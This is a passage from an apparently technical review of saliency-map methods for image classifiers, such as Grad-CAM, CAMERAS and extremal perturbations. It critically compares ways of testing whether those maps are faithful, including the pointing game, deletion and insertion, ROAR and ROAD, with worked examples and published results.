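On PASCAL VOC with ResNet-50, NormGrad's best single layer scored 84.6 per cent in the pointing game, and Grad-CAM's scored 90.3. Rebuffi and his co-authors also combined maps from many layers. This worked best for "linear approximation", the sum of activation times derivative that HiResCAM also uses. Its score rose from 90.2 to 91.2 on ResNet-50 and from 86.4 to 86.9 on VGG-16, with larger gains on difficult images. But Grad-CAM's score on VGG-16 fell from 86.6 to 80.6 even with the best combination.

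The researchers tried four schemes for weighting the layers in the combination, including one that weighted each layer by how much its features varied between images. With those weights, multiplying the linear approximation maps together gained 1.0 point on ResNet-50 but lost 2.9 on VGG-16. Jalwana and colleagues object that choosing layers is itself a heuristic, and these figures support their objection.

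### Searching for a mask

A different approach is to change the image and observe the score. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, used the network's gradient to search for a mask m, with a value of 1 where the image stays and 0 where heavy blur replaces it. The mask should remove as little as possible while lowering the probability f of the class as much as possible, so the method minimises

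λ₁ · Σᵤ (1 − m(u)) + λ₂ · Σᵤ ‖∇m(u)‖^β + f(image blurred according to m).

The first term penalises deleted area, which makes the deletion sparse. The second, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring mask values, which favours smooth regions with simple outlines. Both are external priors, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂.

Fong and Vedaldi's best-known example is a photograph that GoogLeNet classified as "chocolate sauce". The mask deleted the spoon instead of the jar of sauce. They then blurred a box around each object by hand, and blurring the spoon lowered the probability of "chocolate sauce" more. ImageNet's chocolate-sauce pictures seem to contain more spoons than jars, so the network had probably learned to use spoons as a shortcut.

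To illustrate how λ₁ affects such a mask, suppose the probability is 0.6 for the original image, 0.2 with the spoon blurred (5 per cent of the area), and 0.1 with both the spoon and the jar blurred (15 per cent).

| Charge per 1% of area | Delete nothing | Delete the spoon | Delete both | Mask found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.6 | 0.225 | 0.175 | Spoon and jar |
| 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Spoon |
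| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 1.60 | Nothing |

The network is the same in every row, but a viewer who saw only the finished masks would draw three different conclusions about it. The other settings also affect the result, and the next table gives the values Fong and Vedaldi normally used and the expected effect of raising each on this photograph.

| Setting | Usual value | Expected effect of a higher value |
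|---|---|---|
| λ₂, charge for total variation | 0.01 | Speckle disappears, then the spoon's outline rounds off into a blob |
| Size of a mask cell | 8 pixels | Thin parts such as the handle are harder to isolate |
| Width of the blur | 10 pixels | Larger features of the spoon count as deleted, not just its edges |
| Random shifts of the image | up to 3 pixels | The mask cannot rely on exact alignment with single pixels |

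Without these priors, the search finds unnatural patterns that neural networks react strongly to, so the explanation is no purer. In one image, with λ₁ and λ₂ at a tenth of their usual values, the mask contained fine swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, the weights were normal but a constant colour replaced the deleted pixels, and the mask had sharp shapes in the sky and left the pole it should have deleted. Both masks lowered the network's scores, so they were faithful in a narrow sense. Fong and Vedaldi accept that such artefacts are part of the network's behaviour, but they wanted to explain how it works on ordinary photographs. The best argument for a prior on the mask is that it excludes inputs the network would almost never receive.

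Another way to test a mask is to edit the photograph. For a picture of a truck, contrastive Excitation Backprop marked the rear bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the truck's probability from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring the region marked by the mask lowered the probability sharply. The smoothness prior influenced the mask's shape but could not have caused that drop.

Fong and Vedaldi noticed that the method gave poor maps for very small objects, and attributed this to the priors that penalise area and variation. They also varied λ₁ by task, setting it ten times higher for their localisation and pointing tests than for most of their pictures.

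### Fixing the area

The three terms in the 2017 method have no common unit, so it is unclear what a given λ₁ means. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) replaced the penalties with fixed limits. The user chooses an area a, such as 10 per cent of the image, and the method looks for the smooth mask of exactly that area that keeps the class score highest when the rest of the image is blurred.

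For the chocolate-sauce photograph, a mask smaller than the spoon would show the most influential part of the spoon. A mask covering 40 per cent of the image would have to include some of the plate or jar, even if they contributed nothing, because its area is fixed. The researchers therefore computed masks for six areas from 5 to 80 per cent and took the smallest that preserved the original score. The chosen area then depends partly on the network's output, although people still set the list of sizes and the required score.

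To guarantee smoothness, the method builds each mask from a rougher one, m̄, with

m(u) = maxᵥ k(u − v) · m̄(v),

where k is a bump that equals 1 at its centre and falls off on both sides. Take a row m̄ = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and a bump (0.5, 1, 0.5). The result is (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0). An ordinary weighted average would give (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0), so no pixel would be fully kept. The mask can't change faster than the bump does, which rules out speckle but also any real pattern finer than the bump.

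When the area was set to preserve about 15 per cent of a porcupine photograph, the score for "porcupine" was higher than for the whole photograph, so some of the rest must have lowered the score. As expected, larger masks gave higher scores up to the chosen area in 98.45 per cent of ImageNet validation images.

Fong and colleagues also ran the cascading randomisation test on VGG-16, and the masks changed visibly as the layers were randomised, though they showed this only in pictures. This is some evidence that a method with explicit priors need not fail the sanity checks. The search compares masks by the network's own score, so different weights lead to different masks.

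### CAMERAS step by step

Jalwana and his co-authors wanted the detail of a mask search at nearly the cost of Grad-CAM. Their method, CAMERAS, runs the network on several enlarged copies of the image:

1. Enlarge the image from 224 pixels a side to about 1,000, using seven sizes.
2. Run the network at each size, and discard any size at which the predicted label changes.
3. At each remaining size, take the activations of the last convolutional layer and the derivatives of the class score with respect to them, and stretch both to 224 by 224 with bilinear interpolation.
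4. Average the stretched activations over the sizes, then do the same for the derivatives.
5. Multiply the two averages position by position, add up the channels, apply a ReLU and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

The map before rescaling is ReLU(Σₖ W̄ₖ · Āₖ), where Āₖ contains the averaged activations of channel k and W̄ₖ contains the averaged derivatives.

Equal steps would give the sizes 224, 366, 508, 650, 792, 934 and 1,076. The published pseudocode adds a longer step each time and would pass 1,000 pixels at the fourth size, so the researchers probably meant equal steps. At 1,076 pixels, a ResNet's last grid has 34 by 34 cells, and each cell spans about 7 pixels of the original image per side instead of 32.

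The following row of 12 pixels shows why this sharpens the map. The important feature is at pixels 5 and 6. At the original size, the network has three cells, and only the middle one responds, with a value of 6. At double size, it has six cells, and only the third responds, again with a value of 6. The table omits two pixels at each end, where every value is zero.

| Pixel | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
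|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original size, stretched | 0.75 | 2.25 | 3.75 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 3.75 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Double size, stretched | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.38 | 1.88 | 4.13 | 4.88 | 3.38 | 1.88 | 1.13 | 0.38 |

The first map peaks at pixels 6 and 7, and averaging moves the peak onto the feature. The extra precision comes from the network's response to the larger copy, not from a rule about how a map should look.

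CAMERAS is also fast. Jalwana and colleagues report that it takes 0.44 seconds to produce a map for a ResNet, compared with 0.07 seconds for Grad-CAM and 35.8 seconds for extremal perturbations.

### Where the gain comes from

Jalwana and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's weakness to its coarse grid and its single weight per channel. They argue that using a separate derivative at each position would be harmful at a single input size, because derivatives fluctuate too much, but that averaging over several sizes makes the detailed derivatives usable. Rebuffi and colleagues' results show little sign of that harm. On VGG-16, linear approximation, which uses a separate derivative at every position, scored 86.4, while Grad-CAM scored 86.6.

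On a standard ResNet-50, moreover, there are no detailed derivatives at the last layer to recover. They are the same at every position, whatever the size of the image, so W̄ₖ is just wₖ times a constant. Interpolation and averaging are both linear, so they can be done before or after the channels are added up. The CAMERAS map is then

ReLU(average over sizes of Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ, stretched to 224 by 224),

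apart from its overall brightness. That is ordinary CAM, averaged over several image sizes before the ReLU. Any improvement over Grad-CAM on such a network must come from the enlarged copies.

On VGG-16, the derivatives vary by position, so CAMERAS should avoid much of the error that Taimeskhanov and colleagues found, because it multiplies position by position. If no weight connects a region to the output, the derivatives and products there are zero, except where interpolation spreads values across the region's border.

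But averaging activations and derivatives separately introduces its own error. Suppose that at some position a channel has activation 4 and derivative 1 at one size, and activation 0 and derivative −3 at another. The products are 4 and 0, which average 2. The separate averages are 2 and −1, and their product is −2, which the ReLU turns into zero. The map therefore omits a feature that added to the score at one size and took nothing away at the other. Averaging the products instead would avoid this.

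### How free of external priors CAMERAS is

Jalwana and colleagues acknowledge only one possible outside influence, bilinear interpolation, which is a smoothness prior. Even if one counts every cell of all seven grids, a ResNet supplies about 3,600 values for 50,176 pixels, so interpolation fills in more than 90 per cent of the map.

Several other choices also come from outside the network and the image:

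- The layer. CAMERAS uses the last convolutional layer because earlier tests found it the most sensitive to the class. That is a good reason, but it is a person's decision, and in the official code the user names the layer.
- The image sizes. The user sets these too, and the code's example stops at 524 pixels. With the maximum fixed at about 1,000, changing the number of steps between 5 and 10 altered the maps by 7 to 15 per cent on average.
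- The ReLU, which hides evidence against the class as it does in Grad-CAM.
- The label filter. Dropping the sizes at which the prediction changes keeps the map on topic, but it also conceals that the prediction depends on size.

The enlarged copies are the most important addition. They contain no new detail, but objects in them appear at up to nearly five times their original width, and networks trained on 224-pixel crops rarely receive such input. A unit whose receptive field covered a whole dog may now cover only its ear. The final map is therefore an average over up to seven images, only one of which is the image whose prediction needs explaining. SmoothGrad makes a similar substitution by averaging over noisy copies. Averaging over sizes does no harm if the network uses the same features at every size, but an unchanged label isn't enough to establish that it does.

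The theoretical argument for the method has a related gap. Jalwana and his co-authors argue that bilinear interpolation is more accurate when it starts from a finer grid, so adding larger copies can only improve the map. This would follow if all the grids were samples of one true high-resolution signal. But the activations for a copy enlarged to 1,076 pixels are the network's response to a different input, so they may not show how it processed the original.

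For the sanity checks, the CAMERAS paper shows a picture of the cascading test on a ResNet, in which the map breaks up as soon as the output layer is randomized. It gives no similarity scores, so readers can't compare the result with Grad-CAM's. The paper also conjectures that CAMERAS maps will always pass as long as the interpolation is a "first-order function" of signals that originate in the model. That condition is not enough in general, because guided backpropagation also applies a very simple operation to signals from the network, and its maps ignore the last layer. CAMERAS probably does pass on a ResNet, because its formula contains the output weights wₖ with their signs.

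The objection to smoothness priors still has some force. Jalwana and colleagues compared maps for "chain-link fence" and "swing", two classes whose photographs both contain chains. The maps picked out individual knots for the fence and the larger run of the chain for the swing. A mask that must be smooth and compact could hardly show scattered knots, even if the network relied on them. They also report that CAMERAS marked the spoon in the chocolate-sauce picture without any tuning, whereas the mask methods needed settings adjusted to the image, including an area of 8 or 9 per cent. Avoiding that tuning is convenient for someone who doesn't know the answer in advance. But the blurring by hand established the spoon's importance, and the researchers did not run this check for the fence.

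### The pointing game

Most of the numerical evidence for CAMERAS comes from the pointing game, which Zhang and colleagues introduced along with Excitation Backprop. For each class of object in a photograph, a method produces a map, and the map's highest point counts as a hit if it lands on an object of that class. In the version that Rebuffi and colleagues describe, a point up to 15 pixels away from the object also counts. The table gives the percentage of hits on 4,952 test images from PASCAL VOC and about 50,000 from COCO, which has busier scenes and smaller objects.

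| Method | VOC, VGG-16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG-16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Gradient | 76.3 | 72.3 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
| DeconvNet | 67.5 | 68.6 | 30.7 | 30.0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.9 | 77.2 | 39.1 | 42.1 |
| Excitation Backprop | 77.1 | 84.4 | 39.8 | 49.6 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 79.9 | 90.7 | 49.7 | 58.5 |
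| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| NormGrad | 81.9 | 84.6 | – | – |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |
| CAMERAS | 86.2 | 94.2 | 55.4 | 69.9 |

With ResNet-50, CAMERAS scores 69.9 per cent on COCO, compared with 58.5 for the next best method, a 27.5 per cent reduction in errors. It also leads on the difficult images, in which the object covers less than a quarter of the picture and another class is present. It scores 66.4 per cent on these, while guessing the centre scores 19.5, so a bias towards the middle of the image cannot explain the result.

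On VGG-16, CAMERAS gains only 1.2 points over Grad-CAM on COCO, and on VOC it comes fourth, behind extremal perturbations, RISE and Grad-CAM. Jalwana et al. suggest that the gain is greater on ResNet because it is the better classifier. A simpler explanation is that a cell in ResNet's last layer is twice as wide as one in VGG's, so there is more coarseness to correct by enlarging the image. The weaker results on VGG-16 also suggest that the position-by-position derivatives contribute little, because that is the network on which they could have made a difference.

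The game itself favours some external priors. Always choosing the centre of the image hits the object 69.6 per cent of the time on VOC, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. That beats DeconvNet and is only 2.7 points below the gradient on ResNet-50. Guided backpropagation beats the gradient there by 77.2 to 72.3, although its maps stay the same when the last layer is random. Excitation Backprop, which is LRP with only positive contributions, does better still. But guided backpropagation and the gradient score about the same on VOC with VGG-16, and the gradient won by 36.4 to 32.7 in Fong and Vedaldi's test with GoogLeNet on COCO.

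Smoothing helps in the pointing game because only the map's highest point counts. Suppose an object covers pixels 3 to 5 of a row, and the map is (0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0, 5, 0). The peak is at pixel 8, which is a miss. Averaging each pixel with its two neighbours gives 4 at pixel 4 and 1.7 at pixel 8, so the smoothed map scores a hit. If pixel 8 was noise, smoothing corrected an error. But if the network relied most on pixel 8, smoothing made the map less faithful and still turned a miss into a hit. Fong and colleagues had to smooth their masks before scoring them, since a mask of zeros and ones has no single highest point. They added up masks of four different areas and blurred the sum with a width of 9 per cent of the image's shorter side.

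A localization test would penalize any method that correctly explained the chocolate-sauce picture, because the label refers to the sauce but the model relies on the spoon. Fong and Vedaldi did not expect their own method to do particularly well at pointing to objects, because it is designed to find small decisive parts and spurious correlations. CAMERAS locates objects better than Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, which is useful but only weak evidence that it is more faithful.

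### Map density

The pointing game checks only whether a map's peak is in the right place, so a map that also highlights half the background can get a perfect score. Jalwana and colleagues therefore proposed two scores that use the whole map. Positive density multiplies the image by the map, which darkens low-scoring pixels, then divides the network's probability for the true label on this masked image by the map's average value. A high score means that a small bright area is enough for recognition. Negative density does the same with the inverted map, and a low score is better.

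| Method | Positive density: ResNet | DenseNet | Inception | Negative density: ResNet | DenseNet | Inception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMERAS | 3.20 | 3.23 | 3.15 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.33 | 2.35 | 2.18 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 1.04 |
| NormGrad | 1.67 | 1.76 | 2.19 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 0.95 |

These scores depend on the network's output and need no boxes around objects, which makes them better evidence of faithfulness than pointing. But positive density rewards compact maps very strongly. A map with an average value of 0.5 that keeps the probability at 0.9 scores 1.8, while one with an average of 0.2 that reduces the probability to 0.5 scores 2.5. The second map scores higher although it has lost much of what the network needed. When the researchers gradually blended a CAMERAS map into a Grad-CAM map, the score fell steadily, which they took as a sign that the score measures precision.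 The fall shows at least that the score penalises breadth, and CAMERAS was designed to produce narrower maps. The negative scores don't favour small maps in the same way, and CAMERAS has only a modest advantage on them, such as 0.02 over NormGrad on Inception.

### High-resolution methods since CAMERAS

Later methods have mostly looked for the missing detail without enlarging the image. *Poly-CAM* (2022) merges the finer grids of earlier layers with the late layer's grid. It did better than eight other CAM-type methods when the highest-scoring pixels were revealed first, but worse than gradient-based methods when those pixels were deleted. CAMERAS was not among the eight, so the comparison doesn't show whether enlarging the image or using earlier layers works better.

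*FeatUp* (2024) replaces interpolation with a trained upsampler, which turns a 14 by 14 grid of features into a 224 by 224 grid before the class activation map is computed. The upsampler was trained on ImageNet's training images for 2,000 steps while the vision transformer stayed frozen. By the standard that Jalwana and colleagues set, this is a much stronger external prior than bilinear interpolation, because the fine detail depends on what a second model learned from other images. *FeatUp* reports stronger and more precise explanations, judged by how much the classifier's output changes when the most salient region is hidden. This kind of test can show whether the added detail matters to the classifier, which can't be determined from how the upsampler was trained.

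Sharp and smooth maps now tend to do best on different measures. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026), a new high-resolution method had the best pointing scores on photographs of birds and of pets. It was also far better than the CAM methods at finding pixels whose deletion hurts the prediction, scoring 0.164 on the birds against 0.409 for the best of them (lower is better). Score-CAM's smooth, broad maps overlapped best with the animals' outlines in both collections, but its deletion score on the birds was 0.426.

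## Testing maps against the model's behaviour

Removal tests hide the highest-scoring pixels and record how far the prediction falls. They do not require altering the network or having people draw boxes, but their results depend on what replaces the hidden pixels.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) defined the best-known removal tests in *RISE*. Deletion sets pixels to zero a few at a time, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed, so lower is better. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the sharp pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

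On ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion (lower is better) and 0.727 on insertion (higher is better), while Grad-CAM scored 0.123 and 0.677. RISE dims parts of the image to zero, much as the deletion test does, so part of its lead may come from that similarity.

The researchers used different fills for insertion and deletion. For insertion, they started from a blurred image, because a network may mistake oval regions on a plain grey canvas for a balloon. Starting from a blur also gave every method a higher insertion score. They did not use blur for deletion, because a good classifier can infer the detail missing from small blurred regions from their surroundings.

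A linear model shows how much the fill matters. For f = 3x₁ + x₂ and the input (0.2, 1), the score is 1.6. The gradient map is (3, 1), so x₁ is removed first. Gradient times input is (0.6, 1), so x₂ is removed first. The table compares a fill that sets each removed pixel to black with one that darkens it by 0.2.

| Map | Scores with black fill | Area | Scores with darkening | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
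| Gradient | 1.6, 1.0, 0 | 0.9 | 1.6, 1.0, 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Gradient times input | 1.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.7 | 1.6, 1.4, 0.8 | 1.3 |

Gradient times input scores better when the test replaces pixels with black, and the gradient scores better when the test darkens them, although both maps describe the model correctly. The fill determines what the test measures, just as the baseline determines what Integrated Gradients measures.

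Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved a general version of this for linear models. With zeros as the fill, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and RISE get the best possible deletion score. With random noise added to the removed pixels, they give the prize to the gradient and SmoothGrad. (Their noise runs from 0 to 1, so on average it raises the score at a pixel with a positive weight, and strictly the best order is the gradient's in reverse. Either way, only the weights matter and not the pixel values.)

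They also compared more than 15 methods on a ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 fills, including noise, single colours, local averages and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking varied greatly between fills. The insertion ranking was much more stable, but that was because about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data. The test therefore mostly measured how quickly adding a map's top pixels made an unfamiliar starting image recognisable to the network. In deletion, most of the score accumulates while the photograph is still largely whole.

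Replacing removed regions with plausible generated background avoids leaving black holes in the image, but it can give a faithful map a poor score. Picard and colleagues explain this with a network that recognises huskies by the snow around them. A faithful map ranks the snow first, so the snow is removed first. The generator fills the gap with more snow, the prediction survives, and the map scores poorly. When the dog is removed, the generator replaces it with snow as well, which adds evidence for "husky".

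The paper's own fill is an image optimised until the activations entering the network's last layer are zero. It removed more information than the usual fills for the same amount of strangeness. It also looked very different for different networks, which suggests that no single colour or texture is empty for all of them. Most of the standard fills still led the network to predict some class confidently when they covered a whole image.

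*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that deletion favours sharp maps, while insertion favours spread-out ones. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) proposed a measure meant to give consistent rankings, but Picard and colleagues found that the order still changed when they added more methods and fills. Binder and colleagues, for example, used blur and found that guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient. A single removal result like this needs repeating with other fills before anyone relies heavily on it.

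Insertion and deletion curves remain in common use. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises maps directly for these curves and measures faithfulness as the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so a high score partly reflects how well the optimisation worked. The paper sensibly also varies what replaces the removed pixels and tries another measure, the smallest deletion that changes the predicted class.

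### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that a drop in a model's accuracy after pixels are removed can be misleading. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the drop therefore came from the images looking unfamiliar to the original network, and the remaining pixels still held much of the information needed to classify them.

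The ROAR (remove and retrain) benchmark computes a saliency map for every training and test image, replaces the 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels that the map ranks highest with the average colour, and trains five new networks from scratch on the modified images. A better map should lower their accuracy more. An experiment on an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, supports retraining. Removing the useless features first quickly lowered the original model's accuracy, but the retrained model's accuracy held until informative features were removed too.

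The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks on ImageNet, in per cent.

| Ranking of the pixels | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 |
| Edge detector | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.17 | 72.03 | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.29 | 71.18 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 69.35 | 41.55 | 11.09 |
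| VarGrad | 69.24 | 39.23 | 10.41 |

Integrated Gradients did worse than random removal at every level of removal, and guided backpropagation did worse at every level except 10 per cent, where it did slightly better. The results on photographs of food and birds were similar. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not improve the gradient or Integrated Gradients. Squaring each noisy map before averaging helped greatly, as did VarGrad. Squaring a single map helped only slightly, and Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain the difference.

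The drawback of retraining is that it tests a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose that x₂ is always a copy of x₁ and the original network uses only x₁. A faithful map marks only x₁. When x₁ is removed, the new network learns to use x₂, so accuracy stays the same and the map seems worthless. A map that wrongly marked both would do better. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant features and recommend testing several levels of removal, which should reveal a sudden drop in accuracy when the last copy is removed. But that drop gives information about the dataset, not about which copy the original network used.

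ROAR also favours compact maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half the pixels from each photograph in a set of bird images, without using a network to choose them. Accuracy after retraining was 71 per cent when the removed pixels were scattered and 28 per cent when they formed one randomly placed rectangle. A network can guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but a large rectangle can cover the whole bird. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that the two methods that scored best in their ROAR tests appeared to remove whole objects, so shape may account for some of that success.

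Song and his co-authors then blurred the maps from a range of methods. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Across unblurred maps, smoothness alone accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

Blurring may help some maps by making their existing information easier to use, for instance by averaging away the speckle around a real peak. This can't explain the result for the rectangles, which contained no information about a network. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported the same effect. In its ROAR test on small photographs, Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did slightly better than the paper's own method, and smoothing that method's maps removed the gap. With Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation,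 accuracy didn't fall until 70 per cent of the pixels were removed.

### Filling in without retraining

The hole left by the removed pixels can also reveal the answer. If the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right, a good map marks the object and the test cuts it out, but the retrained network can still classify the image from the hole's position. Accuracy stays high, so the good map fails the test.

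Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured this leak on CIFAR-10 in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They trained a network only on the masks, which mark each pixel as removed or kept. With masks from Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad averaging, the network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network given the full photographs.

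Their remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the hole hard to see. It sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

x = (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) / 6 + (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours) / 12.

If the direct neighbours are 6, 6, 3 and 3 and the diagonal ones are all 6, the pixel becomes 3 + 2 = 5. Where neighbours are missing too, the program solves all the equations together, then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the averages.

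The new fill made the results much more consistent. With a fixed colour, the ranking of eight methods from removing the most important pixels first was unrelated to the ranking from removing the least important first (correlation −0.01 with retraining and 0.01 without). With the neighbour fill, the correlations rose to 0.61 and 0.58. The rankings with and without retraining also came to agree, with a correlation of 0.84 for most important first and 0.94 for least important first, so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining. This cut the time to test one method from more than an hour to 33 seconds.

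The SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients ranked last of four variants when the test removed the most important pixels first, replaced them with a fixed colour and retrained the model. It ranked first when the test filled in removed pixels from their neighbours, whether the most or the least important pixels were removed first. Plain guided backpropagation did badly in both orders of removal.

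Scores from the two orders of removal can agree and still share the same error. The neighbour fill assumes that images are smooth, so if a network relies on a patch of snow, the fill replaces it with more snow, much as a generator would. Song and colleagues found that blurring improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons, even more often than it improved ROAR scores. ROAD is still clearly better than filling the removed pixels with grey, and it needs little enough compute for routine use. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) applies ROAD to vision transformers in both orders of removal.

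### A case study with breast MRI

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, examined the effects of such choices using medical scans. Their network, a transformer that reads an MRI volume slice by slice, classifies each breast as "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They tested seven kinds of map on 116 scans. The network was right 57 per cent of the time, though it recognised malignant cases better than the others.

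The deletion test was run with different fills. The black and white fills had values far outside the range of the scans, while a milder fill used the lowest intensity in each scan. Attention masking uses no fill. It blocks the chosen patches inside the transformer, so they play no part in the calculation. The table shows the deletion areas for random removal and four of the methods, where lower is better.

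| Method | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM both combine the transformer's attention weights with gradients, the first across all the layers in sequence.

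With black patches, the methods score almost the same, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than chance. A network that ignored the scan would average about 0.33 over three classes, so the black patches seem to have ruined the prediction almost at once, wherever they were placed. Attention masking separates the methods from random removal far better.

Which method scored better also depended on other evaluation choices. Under attention masking, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied on the full deletion curve. Gradient Attention Rollout did better over the first 30 per cent of removals (0.110 against 0.117, where lower is better), and Grad-CAM did better on insertion (0.637 against 0.621, where higher is better).

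In the tests by Poolpol and colleagues, the same two methods led under every fill, and the confidence intervals of those two overlapped under each one. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that rankings depend strongly on the protocol. The paper also gives two different values for one of the other methods, GMAR, under attention masking (0.412 and 0.445), so small gaps deserve little weight. The fill affected whether the test could detect a difference at all much more than it affected the rankings.

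Some attention maps are the same for every class, so comparing them with Grad-CAM on one class's confidence is not quite fair. The researchers therefore made class-neutral versions of the gradient-based methods by averaging their maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the 0.512 of random removal. Gradient Attention Rollout rose from 0.336 to 0.409, level with the plain attention maps. HiResCAM and Grad-SAM hardly changed. This suggests that much of the advantage of Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, the two leading methods, came from using class-specific information.

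They advise blocking patches through attention when the network is a transformer, and comparing class-specific and class-neutral maps separately. They also want a quantitative test before any clinician interprets a map, because the scores differed widely even though nearly all the class-specific maps marked the lesion in their malignant example. The study covers one task and one network, so its ranking of the methods may not carry over to other scans.

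### Tests with a known answer

Every choice of fill can be disputed, so some researchers build a case in which they already know part of the right answer. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) placed four ImageNet photographs in a 2 by 2 grid and measured what share of a map's positive values fell in the cell of the class being explained. A map spread evenly over the grid scores 0.25. The test has a weakness in an ordinary network, because features in one cell can actually affect the score for another cell's class, as when the two cells show breeds of dog with similar fur and ears.

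They therefore passed each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gave it its own output, which the other three photographs could not influence. Any positive value outside the right cell is then certainly an error. To try to provoke such errors, they put the same class in the top left and bottom right cells.

The table summarises the results for VGG11 and ResNet18, with each method applied at its usual layer.

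| Method | Ordinary grid | Disconnected grid |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Poor, spread over all four cells | Almost perfect |
| Guided backpropagation | Poor | Almost perfect |
| Integrated Gradients | Poor | Almost perfect |
| Grad-CAM | Good | Also marks the second copy of the class |

Grad-CAM failed the test because it gives each channel a single weight, a flaw that also let it highlight a strip of the image that was invisible to VGG-16. Layer-CAM, which keeps a separate weight at each position, passed.

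The near-perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem. No gradient passes back where there is no connection, so any method that multiplies by the weights on the backward pass gets this right automatically. The relevance rules of LRP should pass for the same reason, though Rao and colleagues did not test them. Guided backpropagation passes even though its maps barely depend on the class. The test can detect a map that marks a region that couldn't have affected the output, but the researchers acknowledge that it can't be used to judge the details inside the right cell.

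They also found that Grad-CAM's lead on the ordinary grid came largely from being applied at the last convolutional layer. When they applied Integrated Gradients and gradient times input at that layer, both located the right cell about as well as Grad-CAM.

Smoothing had a similar effect at the level of pixels. On VGG11, blurring Integrated Gradients maps with a kernel 257 pixels wide, on a 448 by 448 pixel grid, raised their score above Grad-CAM's. On the disconnected grid, the same blurring spread values across the borders into cells that could not have mattered, which lowered the score slightly. This drop directly measures the harm from the smoothness prior. The benefit also depends on the network. Blurring gradient times input helped on VGG11 but not on ResNet18 or on a VGG11 with batch normalisation, which recentres the activations and so scrambles the signs of the products.

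Synthetic images allow a finer test. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses artificial birds drawn from separate parts, so that one part can be removed without leaving a hole in the image. If the beak is removed, for example, the fall in the model's score gives an estimate of the beak's importance, which can be compared with the importance the map gives it. This avoids most of the problems caused by filling in removed pixels. However, a network trained on cartoon birds may be much easier to explain than one trained on photographs.

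### Finding bugs with maps

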